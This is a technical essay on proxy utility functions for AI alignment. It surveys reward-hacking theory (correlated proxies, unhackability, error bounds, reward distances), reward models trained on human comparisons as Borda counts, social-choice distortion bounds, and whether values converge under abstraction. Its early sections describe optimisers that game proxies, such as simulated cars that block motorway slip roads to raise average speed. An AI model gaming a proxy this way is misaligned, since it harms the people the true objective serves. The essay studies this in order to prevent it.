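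The same researchers examined one small and one medium-sized open reward model and found that their rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. But earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues had found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true value explains this. If so, checking the tails of *U* would not be enough to show that maximising it is safe.

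### Correlation under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparing optimised behaviour with ordinary behaviour. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the base policy represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A reward function is an *r*-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

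One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated under normal driving. But the policy that maximised average speed made the self-driving cars block the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars stuck on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so it hardly affected the correlation.

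Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true reward that shows how far a policy can safely move from the base policy. In terms of worlds, let *p* be the probability distribution over worlds that an optimiser brings about, and let *U(p)* and *W(p)* be the expected values under it. Then

*(W(p) − W̄)/σ_W ≥ (1/r) · [(U(p) − Ū)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) χ²)]*,

where *χ² = Σ p(x)²/μ(x) − 1* measures how far *p* is from the reference weights. The proof puts both functions on a scale with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The part of *U* that *W* doesn't explain has a variance of 1 − *r*² under the reference weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the weights can shift the average of that part by no more than the square root of (1 − *r*²) times *χ*².

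A maximiser that picks one of 1,000 equally weighted worlds has a *χ*² of 999. For the places in the first thousand-world example, the bound then guarantees only that the chosen world is no more than 1.736 standard deviations below the average of *W*. The worst world is 1.730 standard deviations below it, so the guarantee is almost exact but doesn't rule out even the worst world.

In five experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues compared policies trained to maximise only the proxy with policies trained with an added penalty based on *χ*². The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

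| Environment | Base policy | Proxy only | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

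Maximising the proxy alone gave a worse result than the base policy in every environment, even though all five proxies correlated with the true reward. Adding the penalty gave a better result than the base policy each time. However, these results are for the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and nobody could choose the strength that way without knowing the true reward. A *U* for the whole world would have the same problem. Laidlaw and colleagues also had no perfect true reward for language model answers, so they used a larger reward model, which a policy could also exploit with enough optimisation.

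*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language model training. At first, answers with higher reward also tend to be better. Stronger optimisation then produces kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features dominate their scores.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) maximises performance under the worst reward function that fits the known correlation. In its experiments, this gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. The robust method still needs a base policy and an estimate of the correlation under that policy, which for complete worlds means choosing a reference set.

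### Proxies that can never mislead

A stricter standard would require every increase in *U* to be harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the eight possible combinations of clean rooms have equal weight, we can compare hackability with correlation:

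| True value of each room | Proxy value of each room | Correlation | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.82 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.91 | Yes |

The third proxy has the highest correlation, but it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more. The first proxy has a lower correlation but never ranks two combinations in the wrong order.

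Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all those that may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same is true if the set is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But with a finite set of policies that behave differently, every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and doesn't give them all the same value.

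Two utility functions can rank worlds in the same order, and so share a best world, but rank lotteries over those worlds differently. Suppose three worlds have values of 0, 5 and 10 under *W*, and 0, 8 and 10 under *U*. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the best world and a 40 per cent chance of the worst has an expected value of 6 under both functions. *W* therefore ranks the lottery above the middle world, while *U* ranks it below. *U* has to be a positive affine transformation of *W* to rank all lotteries the same way.

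This example also shows that unhackability is a stricter requirement than Ruthenis's target. A machine that reached the maximum of *U* would reach *W*'s best world too. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is less strict, since it counts optimising the proxy as hacking only if the result is worse than the base policy's.

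### Bounding the largest error

A sufficient condition is that *U* is never far from *W*. Suppose we can shift and rescale *U* so that it differs from *W* by at most *ε* in every world. Let *x\** be an optimum of *U* and *y* a best world according to *W*. Then

*W(x\*) ≥ U(x\*) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ W(y) − 2ε*.

The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because *x\** maximises *U*. So *W* at the optimum of *U* is at most 2*ε* below its maximum.

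The proof works for any set of available worlds, as long as *x\** and *y* are the best worlds in that set. It therefore still holds when the overall optimum can't be reached, which was a problem for both of Ruthenis's criteria. If the maximiser falls short of the highest available *U*, the shortfall adds to the possible loss. For rank orders, if no world's rank under *U* differs from its rank under *W* by more than *k*, the optimum of *U* is at most *k* places from the top of *W*'s order.

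Only two errors matter in the proof, overrating *x\** and underrating *y*. A candidate function could badly underrate most good worlds without doing harm, provided it rates one of the best accurately and doesn't overrate any world the maximiser could reach. This suggests that somebody building *U* should worry much more about overrating worlds than about underrating them.

A bound on the average error is a far weaker guarantee. In the first thousand-world example, worlds are only about two places out of position on average, but the optimum is 999 places out. If the root-mean-square error over 1,000 equally weighted worlds is *e*, the loss can be as large as about 45*e*. For a trillion worlds, the factor is about 1.4 million. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related limit for learned reward functions. When the error is small only on average, for every learning method there is some true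 reward that leads to a loss on the order of the square root of the error times a coverage factor. That factor is large when the data contain little information about the choices that matter.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that a uniform limit on the error is often unrealistic, because in many cases of reward hacking the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. That is a fair objection to assuming the condition holds, but the condition is just as useful as a standard for *U*.

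### Distances between reward functions

Reward-distance measures are meant to compare two functions by how differently optimisers of them would behave. Raw values are a poor guide to this, because multiplying *U* by 1,000 makes it numerically very different from *W* without changing any choice. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which removes such differences and then uses a Pearson correlation. It doesn't require training a policy on either function. In experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments.

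*STARC* (2023) defined regret differently and argued that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret. It proposed a family of distances that give both. The upper bound means that a small distance limits how much one can lose by optimising the wrong function, and the lower bound means that the worst-case loss must be large when the distance is large. In its experiments, STARC distances also followed worst-case regret more closely than EPIC did.

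As *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains, a STARC distance compares two reward functions by replacing each with a standard representative of all those that order policies the same way, then measuring how far apart the representatives are. A distance near 0 means nearly the same order of policies, and a distance near 1 means nearly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

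These measures improve on raw correlation for decisions that unfold over time, because different rewards for individual steps can lead to exactly the same choices. They add less for a single choice among worlds. Subtracting the average and rescaling turns each function into a direction in space, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the first thousand-world example, the angle is about 6 degrees out of 180, and the maximiser still loses everything. Any upper bound on regret based only on this angle must allow for such a loss, so it is informative only at much smaller angles.

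All these guarantees require detailed knowledge of *W*, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that the amount needed is enormous. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. A compact formula for *W* would avoid this problem if somebody knew it was correct, since a short formula can assign the right value to any number of worlds.

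The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. If some of the agent's available policies are better than others, then for any amount of information there is a proxy that improves on present performance, as long as the agent's capabilities are limited enough. So a *U* that only correlates with *W* could be good enough to find moderate improvements on the status quo, even if its optimum is a disaster.

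## What can be learned when people only say which outcome they prefer?

The guarantees for an imperfect *U* all require some knowledge of *W*, and nobody can measure *W* directly. Most evidence about what people want, such as votes and other choices, is ordinal, meaning it shows which outcomes they prefer but not by how much.

Developers of language models depend on this kind of evidence. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it in advance. Developers therefore show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. When people disagree, the training has to merge their choices into one score per answer. The reward model is a working example of a candidate utility function built from ordinal evidence.

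### Reward learning as a Borda count

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option *y* a score *r(y)* and predicts that a person will choose *y* over *z* with probability *σ(r(y) − r(z))*, where *σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)*. Equal scores give *y* an even chance, a lead of 1 gives it a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The model treats the whole population as one slightly inconsistent person, so it's unclear what the scores mean when people want different things.

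Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem that answers this. Suppose we know the share of people *P(y ≻ z)* who choose *y* over *z* for every pair, the pairs come from random draws with weights *μ*, and the model can give each option any score it likes. The fitted scores then put the options in exactly the same order as their Borda scores,

*B(y) = Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z)*,

where the sum runs over all options *z*. This is the average share of people who choose *y* over a randomly drawn option.

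The proof is short. The fitted scores minimise

*L(r) = −Σ μ(y) μ(z) P(y ≻ z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z))*,

summed over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For *r(y)*, this derivative is

*μ(y) Σ μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]*,

and setting it to zero gives

*B(y) = Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))*.

The right-hand side depends on *y* only through *r(y)*, and it rises whenever *r(y)* does. So of any two options, the one with the higher Borda score also has the higher fitted score. The theorem assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite. This assumption fails if, for example, everyone prefers one option to all the others, because raising that option's score would always improve the fit. Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

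The equation guarantees that the reward model matches each option's average win rate, but the model can still get individual comparisons wrong. In Nehring and Pivato's majority cycle, 65 per cent of people prefer a to b, 75 per cent prefer b to c, and 60 per cent prefer c to a. On average, a wins 52.5 per cent of its comparisons with the other two options, b wins 55 per cent and c wins 42.5 per cent, so the reward model ranks b first. It also predicts that about 52 per cent of people will choose b over a, when only 35 per cent do.

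Developers sometimes replace people's answers with the majority's answer before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the cycle, each option wins one such vote, so all three tie.

### From an average percentile to a quota

If people always choose the option they rank higher, *B(y)* is the average percentile of *y* in their rankings. Ignoring ties, this equals one minus the average of *tᵢ(y)*. A reward model trained on comparisons of worlds would therefore give its highest score to the world with the best average percentile, which is close to what the rank criterion requires.

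A high average also implies a quota. Suppose a world's average percentile is 95, so that people prefer 5 per cent of the reference set to it on average. If more than 20 per cent of people preferred at least a quarter of the set to it, they alone would raise the average above 5 per cent. At least 80 per cent of people must therefore place the world in their top quarter. In general, if the average of *tᵢ* is *a*, the share of people who place the world within a depth *d* is at least

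*1 − a/d*.

To guarantee that at least 90 per cent of people rank a world in their top one per cent, its average percentile must be at least 99.9. If two equal camps have opposite rankings, every world's average percentile is about 50, so the formula can't guarantee that anyone ranks a given world in their top half, or in any smaller top share.

The world with the highest average ranking can differ from the one with the most supporters. Suppose 90 per cent of people rank world A first and the rest rank it last, while everyone ranks world B at the 95th percentile. B has the higher average, 95 against 90, but nobody places it in their top one per cent. The average takes account of how much the other 10 per cent dislike A, which the rank criterion ignores. Halpern and colleagues mention a classic complaint against Borda's rule, that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some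 people love and others hate. Because everyone has to live in the chosen world, a bland one may be a smaller risk than one that some people hate.

The guarantee is weaker if people sometimes choose the option they like less. Someone who slightly prefers *y* to *z* may choose *y* only 55 per cent of the time, which moves the Borda score towards one half. If we assume only that each person is at least as likely to choose the option they prefer as the other one, a score of 0.95 implies an average percentile of at least 90. The minimum share of people who place the world in their top quarter then falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

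### Near-duplicate options

The Borda score compares each option with all the others, so it can change when somebody adds another version of an option that is already there. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, 20 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 20 per cent rank them C, A, B. Now add three near-copies of C, between which people choose at random. The average share of comparisons that each option wins changes as follows:

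| Option | With one version of C | With four versions of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 64% |
| B | 50% | 68% |
| C | 30% | 42% each |

After the copying, B overtakes A, although 80 per cent of people still prefer A to B. This happens because more people prefer B to C than prefer A to C, and most comparisons are now with some version of C. The rank criterion is also sensitive to the copying, which reduces the share of people with A in their top two from 80 to 60 per cent.

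Near-copies are common in language model training because a model often gives the same answer in different words. They would be even more common among worlds, since any world has countless variants that differ by a few pebbles. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that copying an option has the same effect as comparing it more often. Near-copies are therefore another form of the problem of how to weight the reference set.

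Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang. They represent the options as points in a space and weight each one by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other option. The four versions of C together then weigh about as much as C did alone. If A, B and C all represent regions of equal size, A returns to 70 per cent and B to 50 per cent, while each version of C wins about 35 per cent. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, adding a near-copy hardly changes any option's score with this weighting. But somebody has to decide how far apart any two options are. A language model's internal representation can supply distances between answers to a question, but for complete worlds, deciding which differences matter is a large part of the original problem.

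### Reward functions that are too simple

The Borda theorem assumes that each option's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score options that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features, and changing one option's score changes the scores of others. This can violate even unanimity, the condition that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option should score higher.

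Suppose the reward must be proportional to how spicy the food is. Three worlds have spice levels of 0, 1 and 10, and everyone likes 1 best, then 0, then 10. The preference for 1 over 0 implies a positive weight on spice. The other two preferences imply a negative weight, and they affect the fit more because the differences in spice are nine and ten times as large. The fitted weight is therefore negative, and the model scores 0 above 1, although everyone prefers 1.

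This function is obviously too simple to fit the preferences, but Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and others showing that the problem affects linear rewards in general. For Bradley–Terry training and each of a broad family of similar methods, some combinations of features and population produce a fitted reward that contradicts a unanimous preference. Later work extended this result to richer kinds of reward function. The theorem does not show how often such failures happen, but it means that a candidate function learned this way needs to be checked even for agreement with unanimous preferences.

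### One comparison per person

Developers often ask each person for only a few comparisons, sometimes just one. If each person makes one comparison, developers can learn only what share of the population prefers each world in a pair, however many people they ask. An even split could mean that nobody cares which world they get, or that half the people strongly want one and half strongly want the other.

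Single comparisons can't settle whether a world meets a quota either. Suppose a world wins half of its comparisons with every other world. Everyone might rank it in the middle, with different people placing different worlds above it. Or half of the people might rank it first and the other half last. Both cases would produce the same answers, but the world is in everyone's top 60 per cent in the first case and in the top 60 per cent for only half of the people in the second.

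Asking each person a second question can give a much stronger lower bound on how many people rank a world highly. Suppose each person compares the world with two others drawn independently from the reference set, and always answers according to their ranking. The share of comparisons the world wins is then its average percentile, written as a fraction, and the share of people who choose it both times is the average of the squared percentiles. These two averages give the standard deviation. If a world wins 95 per cent of all comparisons and 90.5 per cent of people choose it both times, the standard deviation of its percentiles is 5 points. By Cantelli's inequality, at least 94 per cent of people then place it in their top quarter, compared with the 80 per cent guaranteed by the average alone.

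Halpern and colleagues cite stronger results showing that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of types of people. One could then optimise any aggregate of people's utilities, including their product, which can't be optimised with only one comparison per person. Other researchers get similar results by asking people to pick the best of three, or by using how long they take to answer as a sign of how strongly they feel.

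### Strategic answers

People who know how the scores work can also choose their answers to influence the outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that contributors to a reward model can do this both by how they label comparisons and by which comparisons they provide.

The earlier example of the Borda count shows how this can go wrong. Three people rank the options x, y, z, two rank them y, z, x, and y beats x by 7 points to 6 if everyone is honest. If the three claim to prefer z to y, the totals become 6 for x, 5 for z and 4 for y, so their favourite, x, wins. The other two like x least, so they may respond by also claiming to prefer z to y. The totals are then 7 for z, 6 for x and 2 for y, so z wins even though all five people prefer y to z.

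Besides random dictatorship, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a defence against people who manipulate noisy comparisons. The learning method, called Median-of-MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), is approximately strategyproof, which means that a person can gain only a little by lying. One person has little influence on a reward model trained on millions of comparisons anyway, but organised groups could have much more, and more people would organise if the model were going to decide the future of the world.

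### Why rankings can hide a large loss

Even if everyone answers honestly and completely, a rule that uses only rankings may choose an option with much less total utility than the best one. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total to the total the rule achieves. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best total, and a distortion of 4 means it always achieves at least a quarter of the best total.

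Without further assumptions, the Borda count has infinite distortion. Suppose half of the people rank four options a, b, c, d from best to worst, and the other half rank them d, b, c, a. The Borda winner is b, which everyone ranks second. If each person has a utility of 1 for their first choice and 0 for everything else, the total utility of b is zero, while a and d each give half of the people a utility of 1.

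*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reports that the distortion of any deterministic rule grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options, even if each person's utilities add up to one. The plurality rule achieves this growth rate using only first choices. With billions of possible worlds, this guarantee is too weak to be useful. Any useful bound therefore needs an assumption about how people's utilities relate to one another or to their answers.

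### Metric distortion

One such assumption is that people and options are points in a common space, and that each person prefers closer options. The distance from a person to an option measures how bad that outcome would be for them. Distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, so going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The metric distortion of a rule is the largest possible ratio between people's total distance to the option it picks and their lowest total distance to any option, over all rankings and all distances that fit them.

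This gives much better guarantees. The lowest metric distortion that a deterministic rule can achieve is 3. Plurality veto, one of the rules that achieve this, starts by giving each option one token for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a token from whichever remaining option they like least, and the last option with a token wins. For rules that use chance, the lowest achievable metric distortion is between 2.1126 and 2.753.

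Compromise rules, which go down people's rankings until some option has enough supporters, also do well if the quota is moderate. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, proved that Sertel's majoritarian compromise has a metric distortion of at most 5. The previous bound was 11. For a quota that is a share *k* of the population, their bound is

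*max((2 − k)/k, (3 − k)/(1 − k))*.

The two terms move in opposite directions as the quota rises:

| Quota | (2 − *k*)/*k* | (3 − *k*)/(1 − *k*) | Bound on distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 38.2% | 4.236 | 4.236 | 4.236 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 1.7 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 21 | 21 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 201 | 201 |

The bound is lowest, at 2 + √5 (about 4.236), when the quota is roughly 38 per cent. If the quota is very low, a small group that agrees on one option can get it chosen while everyone else splits their support between near-copies of a better one.

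Frank and Peters wrote mainly about approval voting, but their theorem also covers compromise rules with a quota of *q* out of *n* people, for any *k* such that *q* − 1 ≤ *kn* ≤ *q*. A quota of nine tenths satisfies this with *k* = 0.9, so the bound of 21 applies. This bound is the best possible for large populations. For 100 people and a quota of 90, *k* can be as low as 0.89, which lowers the bound to about 19.2.

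### Why a stricter quota can cost more

It seems odd that requiring more supporters should weaken the guarantee. A construction by Frank and Peters shows how it happens. With 100 people and a quota of 90, it looks like this:

| People | Ranking | Distance to a | Distance to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | b, then a, then the rest | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | two personal favourites, then b, then a | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | a first, b last | 1 | 1 |

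At depth 1, no option has 90 supporters. At depth 2, a has exactly 90, from the 89 people who rank it second and the one who ranks it first. Option b has only 89, because the ten rank it third. So a wins, although 99 of the 100 people prefer b to a. The total distance is 209 for a, 19 times the 11 for b.

A strict quota lets a few people decide the result. Option b is perfect for 89 people, but the rule passes over it because it needs 90 supporters. The higher the quota, the more people can be at zero distance from the option that the rule passes over. The winner's total distance from everyone can then be many times that of the best option, and this ratio can grow without limit as the quota approaches 100%.

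Part of the effect comes from measuring the loss as a ratio, which is large whenever the best option is almost perfect. With a quota of 90 and a depth of 3, the rank criterion permits the bad choice, a, but doesn't require it, because b also passes, with 99 supporters. At a depth of 2, only a passes. Since b has the higher average percentile, this is a reason to look at that average as well as the quota.

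The assumption of a common space is strong. Gölz and colleagues object that it implies that if one person likes both *x* and *y*, anyone else who likes *x* must also like *y* reasonably well. The pizza-lover and the seafood-lover don't fit this. If we treat one minus utility as distance, the pizza-lover is at distance 0 from the all-pizza world and 0.2 from the world of free choice. The seafood-lover is also 0.2 from free choice, so by the triangle inequality they should be at most 0.4 from the all-pizza world, but they are at distance 1. Metric bounds therefore don't cover the kind of conflict Ruthenis began with.

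### What hesitation reveals

Gölz and colleagues drop the common space and instead assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses *x* over *y* with probability *σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))*. This is a Bradley–Terry model for each individual rather than for the whole population. The number *β* is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If someone picks their worst option over their best 1% of the time, *β* is about 4.6.

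Inconsistent choices are useful because people waver more when they care less. If the pizza-lover and the seafood-lover always chose what they preferred, they would split evenly between the all-pizza world and free choice. With a *β* of 4.6, the pizza-lover, who would lose only 0.2 under free choice, would pick it about 29 per cent of the time. The seafood-lover, who would lose 0.8 in the all-pizza world, would pick free choice about 98 per cent of the time. In a population with equal numbers of both, free choice would win about 63 per cent of comparisons.

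But some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

*(β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)*

when there are many options, however many people take part. With a *β* of 4.6, this is about 2.34, so the best possible guarantee is about 43 per cent of the highest achievable average utility.

We can put numbers on the population in their proof. Suppose 2.3 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for option a and 0 for everything else. The others have a utility of 0 for a and 0.01 for each of the other options. With a *β* of 4.6, every option wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The average utility of a is about 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for the others, but the answers don't show which option is a. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but it can't move the percentages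 100 times as much, because a probability can't rise above 1.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback matches this limit exactly. It looks for a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the options that no other lottery would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the cycle with a, b and c, the maximal lottery is a 50 per cent chance of a, 20 per cent of b and 30 per cent of c. Option b has the smallest chance, even though the Borda count ranks it first.

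The standard approach has weaker guarantees. When nothing limits which option it can choose, it picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 for a *β* of 4.6. Alipour and Goyal later improved this bound to twice the expression, or about 4.7, for people who submit full rankings with the same kind of noise. Copeland's rule has the same bound. Plurality's distortion can be about 48 for this *β* when there are at least 100 options, and random dictatorship's distortion grows in proportion to the number of options. Noise therefore reverses the classical finding that plurality is the best deterministic rule and Borda has no useful guarantee.

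In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the standard method can then do much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three options in which most comparisons involve c, but the original model almost never produces c. The scores of a and b then depend mainly on how each does against c, which is weak evidence of which of the two people prefer. If a tiny minority loves b, b can score higher than a even though a has a far higher average utility. The penalty stops the model from switching to c, so it chooses b. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with *β*, and if the two options in a comparison are not drawn independently, it has no limit. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee. The standard method's failure resembles the earlier one in which a function ranked the right world highest but the maximiser couldn't reach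 it.

### One world for everyone

The best of these guarantees requires choosing at random, which a utility function gives a maximiser no reason to do. If the function has one best world, maximising it is a deterministic rule. Alipour and Goyal prove that deterministic rules based on comparison percentages, rounded to any fixed precision, have a distortion of at least about 5*β*/8 when *β* is large, compared with *β*/2 for maximal lotteries. Choosing one world by such a rule therefore raises worst-case distortion by at least about a quarter.

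In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead let a system treat people differently. Their method uses one comparison from each person and information about which groups that person belongs to. As the data grow, it achieves the best possible distortion bound within every named group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This works for coffee because different people can drink different coffees. An optimiser that has to choose one world can't give each group its own, though it could choose a world in which people have more of what they individually want.

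Another of their results does apply to a single shared choice. It uses the shortfall, which is how much less utility people get on average from the best shared option than from their own favourites. With enough data, a maximal lottery's average utility is below that of the best shared option by at most a fixed multiple of the shortfall. The multiple is the expression above minus one, or about 1.34 for a *β* of 4.6. In the food example, each person's favourite world is worth 1 to them and free choice is worth 0.8, so the shortfall is 0.2. The maximal lottery's average utility is then at least 0.53, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.34.

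So if Ruthenis is right that some world is nearly as good for most people as their own ideal, simple comparisons are enough to find one almost as good. But single comparisons can't show that he is right. In the example with the small minority, the coin-toss answers would look the same if everyone liked all the options equally, and then there would be no shortfall.

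## Do human preferences agree when stated abstractly enough?

In *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, Ruthenis suggests that people's preferences become more alike as we describe the world in broader terms. The pizza-lover and the seafood-lover disagree about dishes, but both want tasty food. In the broadest terms, most people's preferences might come down to the same utility function over a single variable, such as flourishing or empowerment. This would be a reason to expect some world to be nearly as good for most people as their own ideal. Ruthenis presents this convergence hypothesis as something that people might eventually be able to test.

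### Translating wants into broader terms

A person's values start out as a mix of rules, habits and goals, some about meals and some about the fate of the world, and many of them conflict. Ruthenis describes a way to reconcile them. We convert every value into the same format, such as a utility function, and translate the values into common terms to see where they conflict. We then replace the conflicting values with a simpler function that recommends the same actions as their sum, and restate the result at the most abstract level. The procedure is correct if the person would then act as they would have acted before, given enough time to think.

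Restating values at a higher level requires models of the world with different amounts of detail. Each variable in a coarser model summarises many variables in a finer one. "I'm happy", for example, is compatible with a vast number of arrangements of the atoms in my body. To value a high-level state, a person has to ask what it probably means for the things they already care about. If the world economy is in a certain condition, how happy is their grandmother likely to be? The simplest version of this takes an average:

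*U(h) = Σ P(l | h) u(l)*,

where *u(l)* is the person's utility for the detailed state *l*, and *P(l | h)* is the probability of *l* given the high-level state *h*.

Ruthenis admits that the real translation would be far more complicated, partly because people have preferences about the translation itself. For example, someone who would get a thrill from stealing usually rejects that wish altogether, rather than keeping it for occasions when theft would harm nobody. Someone else may refuse to consider money when choosing whose life to save. Ruthenis worries that, because of such preferences, the only way to work out a person's abstract values is to simulate their mind.

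### The counting argument

Ruthenis gives a counting argument that he thinks slightly supports convergence. There are fewer countries than people, and fewer moods than arrangements of the atoms in a brain. A more abstract description therefore allows fewer distinct preferences, so some people who disagree about the details must agree at the more abstract level.

Grouping worlds into broad classes leaves fewer possible rankings, but this doesn't mean that most people will agree. Suppose six worlds are divided into two classes of three. Without ties, there are 720 ways to rank the worlds but only two ways to rank the classes. If people compare the classes by the average rank of their worlds, half of the 720 rankings favour each class. A population in which all 720 rankings are equally common would therefore be evenly split between the classes.

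If one person's utilities are the negative of another's, their averages are too, so averaging also leaves them opposed at every level unless both become indifferent. This matters for the sadists Ruthenis mentions and for any two camps with opposite preferences. Putting all worlds in one class would always produce agreement, but the agreed function would then give every world the same value.

### Whether the categories are out there

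A commenter on the post made a deeper objection, which is that abstraction only moves the conflict to the question of which concrete worlds an abstract word covers. Suppose we describe the world with only two states, "good" and "bad", and two actions, staying and swapping. Nearly everyone will agree that we should stay if the world is good and swap if it is bad. But people who disagree about which concrete worlds are good will still disagree about what to do.

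Ruthenis replied that this rejects the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that the world itself determines which high-level descriptions of it work. His example is a long list of particles that make up two astronomical bodies orbiting each other, though whoever has the list doesn't know this. The 14 numbers that give the bodies' masses, positions and velocities are enough to predict the orbits closely. That is true of the particles whatever the observer cares about. People's interests affect which systems they study, but the hypothesis implies that people who study the same system should find the same abstractions. These would distinguish two objectively different states, A and B, without labeling either "good" or "bad", and people's values would converge if everyone preferred the same state.

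If the natural abstractions hypothesis is true, everyone would mean the same thing by A and B, which answers part of the objection. But people who agree on what the states are can still prefer different ones, so the convergence hypothesis is a separate claim. The example of the two astronomical bodies also makes the problem look easier than it is. Their 14 numbers are useful because the remaining details hardly affect the orbits, but a detail can have little effect on a society's future and still matter a great deal to the people in it.

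The commenter accepted that "food that tastes good to the person eating it" is a sensible category, but denied that it still describes either person's values. The pizza-lover wants good pizza for themselves and may not care whether a stranger enjoys dinner. Similarly, two people dividing a cake may both want "more cake for me", but the phrase describes a different outcome for each of them. They agree on "people have cake" only because it leaves out how much each person gets, which is what they were arguing about.

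### Six worlds and a flatworm

Ruthenis then proposed a model with six worlds, *a* to *f*. An objective rule puts *a*, *b* and *c* in class *x* and the other three in class *y*. One person ranks the worlds *a*, *b*, *c* and then, far below, *d*, *e* and *f*, which are about equally bad. The other person ranks them *c*, *b*, *a* and then *d*, *e* and *f* as before. Both prefer *x* to *y*. Ruthenis argued that both would be happy enough with any world in *x*, even one picked at random, so they would not need to choose between *a*, *b* and *c*.

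The flatworm example keeps the same rankings but changes what is at stake, since *a* is now the commenter's ideal, *b* the status quo and *c* the flatworm's ideal. Some invented utilities show the difference:

| World | First person | Second person | Commenter | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 | 8 | 100 | 5 |
| *b* | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| *c* | 8 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| *d*, *e*, *f* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
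| Average over *x* | 9 | 9 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

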